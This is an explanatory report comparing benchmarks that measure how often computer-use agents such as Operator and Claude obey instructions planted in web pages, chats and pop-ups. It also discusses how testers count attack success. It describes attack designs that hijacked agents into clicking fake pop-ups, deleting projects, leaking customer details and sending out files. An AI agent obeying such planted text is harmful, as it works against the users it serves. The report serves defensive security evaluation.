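# How often computer-use agents obey injected instructions: differences between models and agent frameworks

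## How injected actions are measured

Computer-use agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user by viewing a computer's screen and operating its mouse and keyboard, or by typing commands. Examples include OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude with computer use. While filling in an expense form or installing a program, an agent may read web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them. Several research groups have measured how often agents do so, and their figures range from 0% to 100%, partly because the groups ran and counted their tests differently.

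### The agent loop

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, divides an agent's work into five steps. The software around the model captures the state of the screen, usually as a screenshot. It combines this with the user's task and a history of earlier steps. The model reasons about what to do next and outputs an action, such as a click at a given point or text to type, which the software executes. A new screenshot shows the effect, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the run reaches a step limit. Clicking became dependable only in late 2024. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give coordinates on a screenshot, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog, so they could not reliably direct a mouse.

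For example, a user might ask an agent to look up a library's opening hours. Below the hours, a visitor has left a comment, worded as a notice to AI assistants, that asks them to open the calculator before continuing. The user's task doesn't require a calculator, so if the agent opens one, the injection has worked. A real attacker would ask for a private file instead. The injection can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen as parts of one input, and language models do not reliably separate instructions they should trust from text they should only read. Screenshots also make filtering harder. Jones and colleagues point out that the planted text reaches the model through the pixels, so a filter that cleans only the page's underlying text misses it.

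### Two kinds of agent, and the framework around them

In *RedTeamCUA*, a benchmark of injection attacks, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) sort agents into two groups. Adapted general models are general-purpose models that can read images, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, connected to a computer through generic software. Specialised computer-use agents have been trained for computer use, or run with their developer's own computer-use tools, as Operator does. A model can appear in both groups, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet does, because they tested it once through the default software of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and once with Anthropic's tools.

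That surrounding software is the framework, also called a scaffold or harness, and it shapes a rate in at least four ways.

The agent framework determines what the model receives. Most frameworks supply screenshots, and some add an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen. When Liao and colleagues added the tree, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic's tools completed injected actions less often (16.4%, down from 31.2%). Its success rate on users' own tasks also fell, from 77.2% to 66.7%. Operator's rate of completing injected actions changed little, from 7.6% to 8.5%.

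The agent framework determines how the model can act. A browser agent, which works only inside a web browser, cannot delete a file on the user's disk even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so. In the OSWorld framework, an adapted model writes short Python programs that can combine several clicks and keystrokes in one step, while a specialised agent tends to take one action per step. Liao and colleagues limited most of their runs to ten steps, which gives the specialised agent less room to finish any task, including the attacker's.

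The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request, is also part of the framework. Liao and colleagues wrote different prompts for the two kinds of agent, but both included the machine's password and permission to use it for administrator commands. An agent could therefore carry out an injected command that needed administrator rights, but might have stalled without the password.

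Finally, results depend on which checks are active during the test. Operator pauses for the user's approval before important actions (a confirmation check) and halts when a detector suspects an injection (a safety check). Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes classifiers that scan whatever the tool returns, including screenshots, and steer the model to check that a suspicious instruction really came from the user. In a 2025 copy of the documentation, the classifiers instead steered the model to ask the user for confirmation before its next action. Developers can have this layer turned off, and the description applies to those who use Anthropic's tool, so a test that runs Claude through a generic framework may well measure the model without it. Tests also rarely have a person present to answer confirmation requests, so the tester has to assume an answer. An agent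 will score far better if the assumed user is always alert than if the user approves everything.

The framework, or scaffold, also affects results when there is no attack. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, observe that the same model can look competent under one scaffold and helpless under another, because scaffolds offer different views and actions. They recommend comparing scores only when testers have fixed and disclosed the operating-system image, the application versions and the scaffold.

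### Three rates

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent completed the injected action. The attempt rate is the share in which it began the injected action, whether or not it finished. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, a benchmark of instructions displayed on web pages, write the two as

attempt rate = N(attempted) / N  and  success rate = N(successful) / N,

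where N is the number of test cases. Every success begins as an attempt, so by these definitions the attempt rate is at least as high as the success rate.

The gap between attempt rate and success rate can be large. In one part of RedTeamCUA, the injected task was to take a file from the user's machine and post it on a forum, which requires many steps in several programs. GPT-4o attempted this in 88% of cases but never completed it. Judged by success rate alone, the agent would seem safe from this attack, when it only lacked the skill to carry it out. Attack success rate therefore depends on both how readily an agent follows planted instructions and how well it uses a computer. A model that improves only at computer use will show a higher attack success rate than its predecessor.

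Success on the user's own task is the third figure needed, since an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. When testers measure it under attack, the step limit can affect this score. Liao and colleagues found that some hijacked agents used up their ten steps before they could return to the user's task, and they attributed the low scores of several specialised agents to this rather than to poor ability. In fifty cases run from the start of the task with a limit of fifty steps, Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the user's task every time the attack succeeded. The user then gets the result they asked for and has little reason to suspect an attack.

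### How counting and selection move a rate

Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers usually repeat each case and must decide how many successful attacks make it count as broken. If an attack works in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it works at least once in K independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 20% and K = 3, that is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The chance of at least two successes in three runs is 10%, and the chance of three is under 1%.

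In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users themselves to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot. They criticise a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and its rival only one. A request that succeeds in 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. They liken the published comparison to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly.

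Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as broken if the attack succeeded in any run. They also published the rates for at least two successes and for all three, so the average single-run rate can be calculated for real agents. It is the sum of the three published rates divided by three, because a case with two successes is counted in two of the rates and a case with three is counted in all of them.

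| Rule | Calculated, every case at 20% per run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's tools | Operator, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run in three succeeds | 48.8% | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| Average single run | 20.0% | 32.3% | 2.9% |
| At least two succeed | 10.4% | 32.5% | 1.1% |
| All three succeed | 0.8% | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Claude's rate is nearly six times Operator's on the first rule, eleven times in an average run and about 180 times on the last rule, though Operator's 0.1% there is a single case. The ranking is the same under every rule, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used. If every case had carried the same 32.3% chance of success against Claude, 69% would have succeeded at least once in three runs. Only 42.9% did, so some attacks must have worked nearly every time and others hardly ever. Cao and colleagues average their three runs in VPI-Bench,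 so a 40% rate there describes a more easily hijacked agent than a 40% rate in RedTeamCUA, other things being equal.

The measured rate also depends on where the agent starts. In an end-to-end evaluation, the agent must find its own way to the page with the injection, and getting lost counts as resistance. A decoupled evaluation, the main design in RedTeamCUA, starts the agent on that page. If an agent reaches the page in 60% of runs and then obeys the injection half the time, its end-to-end rate is 30% and its decoupled rate is 50%. If better navigation gets it to the page in 90% of runs and it is still just as likely to obey once there, the end-to-end rate rises to 45% while the decoupled rate stays at 50%. The decoupled rate is therefore the better measure of resistance, but the end-to-end rate is closer to what a user would face.

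To save money, testers often run only attacks that worked before. This raises the measured rate because the kept attacks are stronger on average, and because some of them worked before only by chance. For example, if 100 attacks each succeed in 20% of runs, about twenty will work on the first try. Those twenty have a success rate of 100% on that try, but about 20% when they are run again. RedTeamCUA gives a sense of the combined effect. Operator's rate was 7.6% over the whole benchmark and 46% on the fifty cases with the highest success across all the agents tested. Selection also complicates comparisons between model generations when the attacks were chosen partly for their success against older models. Some of those successes were luck and don't recur when the attacks are run on a newer model, which makes it look more resistant than it is.

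A measured rate of zero needs the same caution. A 2026 repetition of published attacks recorded no successes in 140 trials, but the usual 95% interval for that result extends up to a true rate of 2.6%. An agent with that rate would resist all 140 attacks 2.5% of the time if the trials were independent (0.974 to the power 140 is about 0.025), and it would carry out at least one of a hundred such injections with a probability of about 93%. The uncertainty is larger if the trials were repeats of a few cases. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones tried, so it does not apply to an attacker who rewrites the text after watching it fail.

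### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Some testers use a script to check the machine after the run, for example to see whether a file is gone or a service has stopped. The script applies the same test every time, and injected text cannot sway its result. But it detects only the outcomes it was written to check for. If it checks for permanent deletion, an agent that moved the file to the trash might be recorded as having resisted. A check of only the final state also misses failed attempts to carry out the injected instruction.

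Other studies have a language model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent pursued the injected task. A model can recognise an attempt, or an unexpected way of causing the same harm. But the record contains the injection, which may mislead the judge as well as the agent. Liao and colleagues therefore used scripts to measure attack success and GPT-4o only for the attempt rate. Cao and colleagues had three models vote on whether the agent attempted the injected task and whether it completed it. The majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions.

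Accuracy of 95% sounds ample, and for high rates it is. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation:

expected measured rate = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

If a judge catches 95% of successful injections and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, a true success rate of 50% is measured as 50%, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 9.5%, because most of the cases are failures and each can produce a false alarm. Errors can also differ between agents. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge errs in different directions, the measured rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

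Scripts are less reliable than their reputation suggests. In July 2026 Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people, working blind, labelled 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken, for instance by a dead search engine. The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 21.7% on WebArena, whose string matching rejected acceptable answers. The samples are small, and the two human groups agreed only moderately on the runs they both labelled.

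All five are capability benchmarks, which measure whether agents can do ordinary tasks, so the 15.3% figure should not be used to correct attack test results. The same faults could still occur in attack tests. If a checker missed a completed injection, or the injected action was impossible from the start, the test would count the result as resistance. Missed injections would be less common for agents that seldom obey, because they complete fewer injections.

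Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so their audit could not detect false successes. *Veritas* (2026) reports errors in both directions for another capability benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Of 82 task checkers audited, 27 accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. Among 158 individual faults that a second AI agent tried and failed to refute, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. In an injection test, a similarly lenient checker would record attacks as successful when the agent had not completed the injected action.

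## The first comparisons, 2024 to mid-2025

Tests comparing how computer-use agents respond to injected instructions began to appear in late 2024. The models in those tests are now outdated or withdrawn. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written imitations of several early attacks on newer models, and nearly all the attacks failed. A planned run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet never happened because Anthropic had withdrawn the whole Claude 3.x family. The early results led to a prediction that later tests could check, that agents would become easier to exploit as they became better at using computers.

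### Clicking on pop-ups

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, drew fake pop-up windows onto agents' screens and counted how often the agents clicked on them. They tested five adapted general models on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps, and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena (a set of sandboxed copies of websites), with a limit of 30 steps. They tested each model twice on the desktop tasks, once with only a screenshot and once with the accessibility tree and a screenshot that had a number on every button and link. The web agents all had the second kind of input.

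The set-up favoured the attacker. Each pop-up displayed a summary of the user's request, so that it seemed to belong to the task, and told the agent exactly where to click. A real attacker would rarely know the request. The pop-up appeared at every step where the screen had enough free space, and clicking it did nothing, so the agent could click it again moments later.

Zhang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of steps with a pop-up on the screen in which the agent clicked it, rather than the share of test cases. An agent that clicks once in a task with ten such steps scores 10%, although one click may be all an attacker needs. They therefore also counted the share of tasks with at least one click. The two figures were usually similar, but differed when the step rate was low. In one trial, they repeated a warning against pop-ups at every step and slightly reworded the attack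 in response. GPT-4 Turbo then clicked in 10.4% of steps, but in 44% of tasks.

| Share of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, numbered screenshot and text | Web, numbered screenshot and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.3% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 91.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% | 88.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 78.4% |
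| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 96.0% | 94.8% | 76.8% |
| Mean | 93.0% | 92.4% | 73.1% |

The fifteen rates average 86%, the headline result that Zhang and colleagues reported. Most of the differences between models are too small to interpret. Steps within one task are not independent, so the number of tasks is a safer sample size than the number of steps. With 50 tasks, a 95% interval around a rate of 93% extends about 7 points either way, and with 72 tasks an interval around 73% extends about 10. These intervals are too wide to separate any of the models in the middle column. The gap between Gemini's 80.0% and the older Claude's 100.0% is larger than chance would usually produce, but Gemini's advantage shrank to a few points when the same tasks came with numbers and text. The gap created by GPT-4o's lower rate on the web is borderline, since it is the widest of ten possible gaps in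 that column. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, had indistinguishable rates.

Skill at ordinary tasks made no visible difference either. With numbered screenshots and no pop-ups, GPT-4o completed 6% of the desktop tasks and the October version of Claude completed 58%. With pop-ups, their click rates were 91.2% and 94.8%. Clicking a button whose position is given takes little skill, so this test mainly measures how readily agents follow a planted instruction.

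What the agent saw affected click rates more than which model it used. Zhang and colleagues varied the pop-ups for GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the web. The agents clicked blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps, so they were responding to the words rather than to clutter on the screen. When a generic virus warning replaced the summary of the user's request, the screenshot-only agent still clicked in 90.0% of steps, but the desktop agent with text did so in 58.3% and the web agent in 1.1%. The researchers suspected that safety training on text had taught the models to distrust such warnings when they could read them in the accessibility tree. When the summary was a language model's guess at the user's aim, based on the contents of the screen, the three rates were 53.9%, 34.4% and 8.0%. The 86% figure therefore applies to attacks in which the attacker knows what the user asked for.

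Text in the accessibility tree could also make agents more vulnerable. Removing the pop-up's description from the tree, while leaving the pop-up on the screen, lowered the desktop rate from 91.8% to 68.1% and the web rate from 62.1% to 42.9%.

Telling the agent in the system prompt to ignore pop-ups changed each of the three rates by less than 3 points, and one of the desktop rates rose to 95.9%. A more specific warning, which also told it to ignore instructions to click, lowered the desktop rates to 52.0% and 72.3% but left the web rate at 60.2%. With this warning, the screenshot-only agent still completed only 6% of its users' tasks.

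The test did not distinguish agents that were suspicious of a pop-up from agents that failed to click it for other reasons. When the pop-up no longer gave its own position, GPT-4 Turbo's rate with screenshots alone fell from 93.3% to 11.3%, because the model was bad at locating things on the screen. With numbered elements, the rate fell only to 72.8%. Agents also ignored pop-ups because they believed the task was finished, because the answer was already on the page, or because the user had mentioned the terminal and they went straight to typing commands. In some successful attacks, the agent's written reasoning described the correct next step but the agent clicked where the pop-up told it to, so a judge that read only the reasoning would have recorded no attempt.

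Pop-ups also worked on agents that saw no images at all. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, a testing framework from ServiceNow Research, attacked browser agents that read only the accessibility tree. They assumed an attacker who buys advertising space and hides instructions in parts of a banner or pop-up that software reads and people do not see. Their tasks came from WebArena, with 114 on a copy of a discussion forum and 192 on a copy of a shop. The forum results were:

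| Model | User's task completed, no attack | Banner succeeded | Pop-up succeeded | Attack succeeded, both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.3% | 48.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.3% | 60.5% | 88.5% | 96.4% |

The published error margins match one standard error for 114 tasks (3.7 points for GPT-4o's 80.7%), so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. The 20-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude on banners is well outside that interval, but the differences when both attacks were present are not.

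The ranking was different on the shop website, where banner attacks succeeded in 25.0% to 40.6% of tasks and Claude was the most vulnerable of the three. Pop-up attacks on Claude had a 42.7% success rate there, less than half the rate on the forum. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to context, but their test does not identify a more specific cause. Comparing two models on one website is weak evidence of which is safer in general.

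They also tried two detectors that watch the agent and abort the task if they find an attack. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, barely helped: banner attacks on the forum succeeded against GPT-4o 76.3% of the time with it and 80.7% without. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, cut every attack rate on the forum to zero, but it did so by stopping the run, so the agents completed none of their users' tasks while under attack. Without an attack, the judge lowered task success only slightly, from 21.2% to 18.6% for GPT-4o and from 26.3% to 21.9% for Claude, drops of about one standard error.

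### Completing an attacker's task

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a harder and more realistic test than one in which the attacker can put almost anything in bought advertising space and only needs the agent to click a window. Its attacker is an ordinary website user who can write posts, comments and bug reports but cannot change the page layout or create pop-ups. The sites are VisualWebArena's copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of a forum like Reddit.

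The attacker had 21 goals, each of which the agent could carry out on the site, such as deleting a project, adding an outsider as its owner or changing the email address on the user's account. The user's own request was trivial, such as leaving a comment or upvoting a post. Combining each goal with two user requests and two forms of injection gave 84 test cases (21 × 2 × 2). One form stated the attacker's demand openly in the post. The other asked the agent to follow a link and included the demand only in the link itself.

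They scored each run twice. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the injection had diverted it, which corresponds closely to an attempt. A script then checked the website's final state to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. They called the second figure "end-to-end", meaning that the attack ran to completion, not that the agent had to find the planted text on its own.

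In the April 2025 version, the agents ran in three frameworks. The VisualWebArena framework gives the model a text description of the page, with or without a numbered screenshot, and lets it act by naming an element's number. It logs the agent in beforehand and shows the model only the current page. Anthropic's reference implementation gives Claude a full desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The agent sees screenshots, keeps the last ten along with everything it has written, and must open the browser, log in and type the address itself. The third framework, a tool-calling loop for OpenAI's models, delivers the page as tool output and keeps up to three past views. This design was meant to use the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's training that teaches models to give tool output less authority than messages from the user or developer.

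The last column below is calculated from the published rates. It assumes that every completed attack also counted as an attempt.

| Model and framework | Attempt rate | Attack success rate | User's task completed | Share of attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, VisualWebArena, text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini, tool-calling loop | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena, text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% | 4% |
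| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena, text and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% | 8% |
| o1, tool-calling loop, system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% | 19% |
| o1, tool-calling loop, developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's framework | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's framework | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% | 7% |

The agents began to obey injected instructions in a third or more of the cases, often for absurd reasons, but they rarely completed the attack. Some started deleting a whole project because a stranger's note claimed they had to do so before they could comment on it. Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 16.7%, and most of them are based on very few completed attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed five attacks out of 84, Claude 3.7 Sonnet three, and GPT-4o one or three, depending on the input it received.

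Only OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, clearly stands out. It completed 14 of 84 attacks (95% interval about 10% to 26%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed three (1% to 10%). The other agents can't be ranked by attack success rate. The two Claude models attempted 58.3% and 53.6% of the attacks and completed 6.0% and 3.6%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Since all 84 cases derive from 21 goals, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than these intervals.

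Attempt rates are less noisy, and several gaps are too wide to be due to chance, including the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.3%) and GPT-4o (32.1%). But no Claude model ran in the same framework as an OpenAI model, so the test can't show whether the model or the framework accounts for the gap. Claude's framework may even have lowered its attempt rate, because Claude had to find its own way to the planted text.

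GPT-4o mini is the only model that appears in two frameworks. Its attempt rate was 34.5% in VisualWebArena and 53.6% in the tool-calling loop, where the instruction hierarchy should have helped. Its success on users' tasks was lower in the loop, at 29.8% compared with 75.0%. The loop also changed how the model issued commands and how much it remembered, so the hierarchy itself may not have done harm. But putting web content in the lowest-ranked messages did not reliably protect the model. For o1, moving the framework's own instructions from the system message to the developer message cut attempts from 72 cases to 49, but successful ones only from 14 to 13. The researchers called the effect intriguing because the user's request and the planted text had not moved.

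A warning about planted instructions in the system prompt roughly halved GPT-4o's attempt rate, from 32.1% to 16.7% with text alone and from 42.9% to 22.6% with screenshots. GPT-4o mini's rate barely changed, from 34.5% to 33.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 58.3% to 51.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 53.6% to 50.0%, changes that chance could explain. As with the pop-ups, attacks were less effective when the attacker did not know the user's request. With the warning in place, planted text that did not refer to the request lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt rate from 50.0% to 32.1% and GPT-4o's from 22.6% to 7.1%.

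### Protected by their own failures

To find out why so few attacks were completed, the WASP team labelled each action GPT-4o took on the 21 attacker goals by whom it served. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. After that it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often it became confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even while it reasoned that it was pursuing the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence", since most of the goals take several correct steps in a row and GPT-4o seldom managed that even for users. It succeeded 14% to 19% of the time on ordinary WebArena tasks for the same two kinds of site.

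The argument can be put as a product:

attack success rate = attempt rate × share of attempts completed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet began following planted text in 58.3% of cases and finished the attack in 10.2% of those, for an attack success rate of about 6.0%. A later model that was just as willing to follow planted text but could finish whatever it started would have a rate of 58.3%, nearly ten times as high. The researchers therefore warned that hijacking might become more effective as agents improved, unless developers added proper mitigations. Limited ability also explains why GPT-4o failed to finish the file thefts it began in RedTeamCUA.

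In WASP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with developer-message instructions each attempted the attack in 49 of 84 cases, but Claude completed five of those attacks and o1 completed thirteen. They differed in their ability to finish the task, which depends on both the model and the framework. Claude had to control a mouse on a desktop, while o1 could specify the element it wanted.

The rest of the evidence for the prediction is weaker than it first appears. On ordinary WebArena tasks, o1 succeeded 21% of the time and GPT-4o with text 19%, yet o1's attack success rate was more than ten times as high. General ability can't account for that gap. Memory is probably part of the explanation. The VisualWebArena framework keeps no earlier pages, so an agent that reads a demand in a post and then moves to another page can no longer see the demand. GPT-4o with screenshots completed none of the 42 attacks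 that stated their demand openly, while o1, which kept up to three past views, completed ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at only 2% of the ordinary tasks, the lowest figure reported for any agent, but still completed more attacks than GPT-4o.

The ceiling of 58.3% is also too high. An agent that follows a link has been diverted, but it may not yet have seen the attacker's demand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was diverted in 85.7% of the link cases and completed the attack in 4.8%. When the demand was in plain view, it was diverted in only 31.0% of cases and completed the attack in 7.1%. The researchers thought that the screen may not have shown the full link, in which case Claude would not have seen the demand. On the plain-view cases alone, completing every attack it began would still have raised its completion rate about fourfold.

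The other early tests fit the prediction when the injected action took some skill, but gave no evidence about it when the action took none. Agents willing to click on pop-ups could do so however poor they were at other tasks, except that GPT-4 Turbo could not find a pop-up that didn't state its position. Boisvert and colleagues also tested customer-service agents, which call software functions instead of operating a screen. The agents read a product catalogue in which an attacker had planted requests for the customer's personal details. GPT-4o mini completed the fewest ordinary tasks (19.7%) and gave up the details in 17.4% of runs. GPT-4o completed 51.3% and gave them up in 34.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 67.2% and gave them up in 39.1%. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude could be chance, but the gap between GPT-4o mini and the other two is not. Boisvert and colleagues' banner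 attacks on the forum did not follow this pattern, since GPT-4o obeyed more often than Claude, which was better at the user's tasks.

The prediction concerns only the share of started attacks that a model completes. Developers could also train models to start fewer injected tasks, and whether the attack success rate rises or falls depends on which share changes faster. If a successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the attacks it started, it would have to start fewer than 6.7% of all attacks, down from 58.3%, to keep its attack success rate from rising above 6.0%. Neither share changed by more than chance could explain between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the only successive models that WASP ran in the same framework.

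## Operator with and without its checks: the RedTeamCUA benchmark

WASP did not run Claude and OpenAI models in the same framework, so it could not separate a model's effect from that of the software around it. RedTeamCUA, a benchmark by Liao and colleagues at Ohio State University, comes closer to doing so. They ran two Claude models through a generic framework and again with Anthropic's own tools. They also ran Operator twice, once with its checks working and once with a simulated user who approved everything.

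### A desktop joined to three websites

The test environment connects a virtual Ubuntu desktop, taken from OSWorld, to private copies of three web platforms: ownCloud for file sharing, a forum like Reddit, and RocketChat, a workplace chat service like Slack. The benchmark can test whether an agent reads a stranger's text on a website and then damages files on the desktop. WASP could not measure this because it had only websites. After each run, the desktop returns to a saved state.

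Three of the nine possible user goals involve installing software, three changing a system setting, and three setting up a project. In each case, the user asks the agent to find instructions on one of the platforms and carry them out on the desktop. Because these tasks require the agent to follow what it reads on a page, they favour the attacker more than a request to compare prices would.

The attacker has 24 goals. Five are to send one of the user's files to the attacker, fourteen are to delete, alter or lock files, and five are to overload the machine or stop a service. Each is paired with each of nine user goals, and every pair appears in four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the planted text can be in plain language or code. That makes 864 cases (9 × 24 × 4).

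The attacker can only write where any user of the site could, in a comment, a chat message or a shared document. They don't see the user's request, but they guess what readers of that page want to do and present the harmful step as a requirement for doing it. Every model gets the same text, and nobody rewrites it after a failure. Each page contains one injection with little other content around it.

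The evaluation is decoupled, meaning that a script opens the page with the planted text and then the agent takes over. This design was chosen because GPT-4o often got lost before reaching the text in trial runs. Some agents still wasted steps leaving the page to check that it was the right one, so Liao and colleagues reworded the requests to say that it was. On fifty difficult cases, Operator's attack success rate was 46% when it started on the page and 10% when it had to find the page itself.

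### Results for seven agents

The first two columns below count a case if the attack succeeded, or the agent attempted it, in at least one of three runs. The last column is calculated from the published rates for one, two and three successes.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Attempt rate | Attack success, average single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, generic framework | 66.2% | 92.5% | 54.3% |
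| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generic framework | 41.4% | 64.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generic framework | 39.3% | 59.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's tools | 31.2% | 74.4% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's tools | 42.9% | 64.4% | 32.3% |
| Operator, checks ignored | 30.9% | 47.8% | 17.8% |
| Operator, checks on | 7.6% | 14.1% | 2.9% |

These averages depend on the mix of attacker goals. The published percentages fit a total of about 834 scored cases, and well over half of them involve deleting, altering or locking files, which usually takes one command. GPT-4o completed 92% of the attacks that delete, alter or lock files, 51% of the attacks on the machine's resources and services, and 10% of the file thefts. Its average would be 51% instead of 66% if the three groups had equal weight. Operator with its checks ignored completed 40%, 29% and 7%, respectively.

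Most agents were easiest to hijack through the chat service. GPT-4o completed 30% of the file thefts there and none on the other two platforms. Liao and colleagues suggest that an agent may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending a file is natural in a chat.

Compared with the generic framework, Anthropic's tools lowered the attack success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10 points and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost 4. The rise is small enough to be chance. The fall is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show greater resistance, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted more attacks with Anthropic's tools (74.4%, up from 64.3%). It completed about 42% of the attacks it attempted, down from 64%. It also finished fewer of its users' tasks (77.2%, down from 96.8%), which Liao and colleagues attribute to the ten-step limit. More steps might have removed the apparent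 benefit.

Translating commands may also have introduced errors. The specialised agents' commands don't match the format that OSWorld accepts, so GPT-4o converted each one into code before the desktop ran it. The adapted models wrote that code themselves.

### The gap between GPT-4o and Operator

Operator's model is itself built on GPT-4o, so it is tempting to treat the 58.6 points between their attack success rates as the benefit of Operator's safety measures. The run with the checks ignored divides this gap in two:

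66.2 − 30.9 = 35.3 points without the help of the checks, and

30.9 − 7.6 = 23.3 points from the checks.

About 60% of the gap therefore remains when the user approves everything. The split is similar for an average single run, where 36.5 points of the gap remain and the checks account for 14.8.

The 35-point difference can't be attributed to any one cause. OpenAI had trained Operator's model to use a computer and resist injections, and that model may have started from a different version of GPT-4o. The agents also had different system prompts and ways of acting, and only Operator had the translation step. Running Operator's model in the generic framework, or GPT-4o in Operator's, would have helped separate these possible causes.

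Without the checks, Operator attempted 47.8% of the attacks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-4o. It completed about 65% of those it attempted, not far below GPT-4o's 72%. Most of the difference is therefore in how often the agent started to obey, and a lack of steps or skill to finish can't alone explain it. This fits OpenAI's account of the training, but a different system prompt could also have contributed.

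The number of points attributed to the checks also depends on the order of subtraction. The checks stopped roughly three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Operator. If they had worked equally well on GPT-4o, they would have cut its attack success rate by about 50 points, to 16%. Liao and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with such checks. The 23-point reduction was therefore measured on a model that was already harder to hijack, and the reduction could be larger on a more vulnerable one.

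### What the checks assume about the user

Both kinds of check in Operator end with a question to the user. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the safety check raised an alarm, or if Operator asked for confirmation while carrying out the injected action. Confirmation requests that came up only during the user's own task did not count. The 7.6% rate therefore applies if the user always recognises the attack when Operator stops to ask, and the 30.9% rate applies if the user never does.

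OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published at the product's launch in January 2025, reports that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, on a set of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI's measurements don't cover how people answer when asked. OpenAI presents confirmations as protection against the model's own mistakes. In 100 typical requests, the model without safeguards made 13 mistakes, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, and confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%.

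OpenAI tested the model on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The final model followed the injected instructions in 23% of them, compared with 62% for a model with no mitigations and 47% for one with only a protective prompt. With so few scenarios, the 95% interval around 23% runs from roughly 11% to 40%. Some of the improvement may also be a selection effect, because the scenarios were chosen for having fooled earlier versions. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning, and the safety check caught it.

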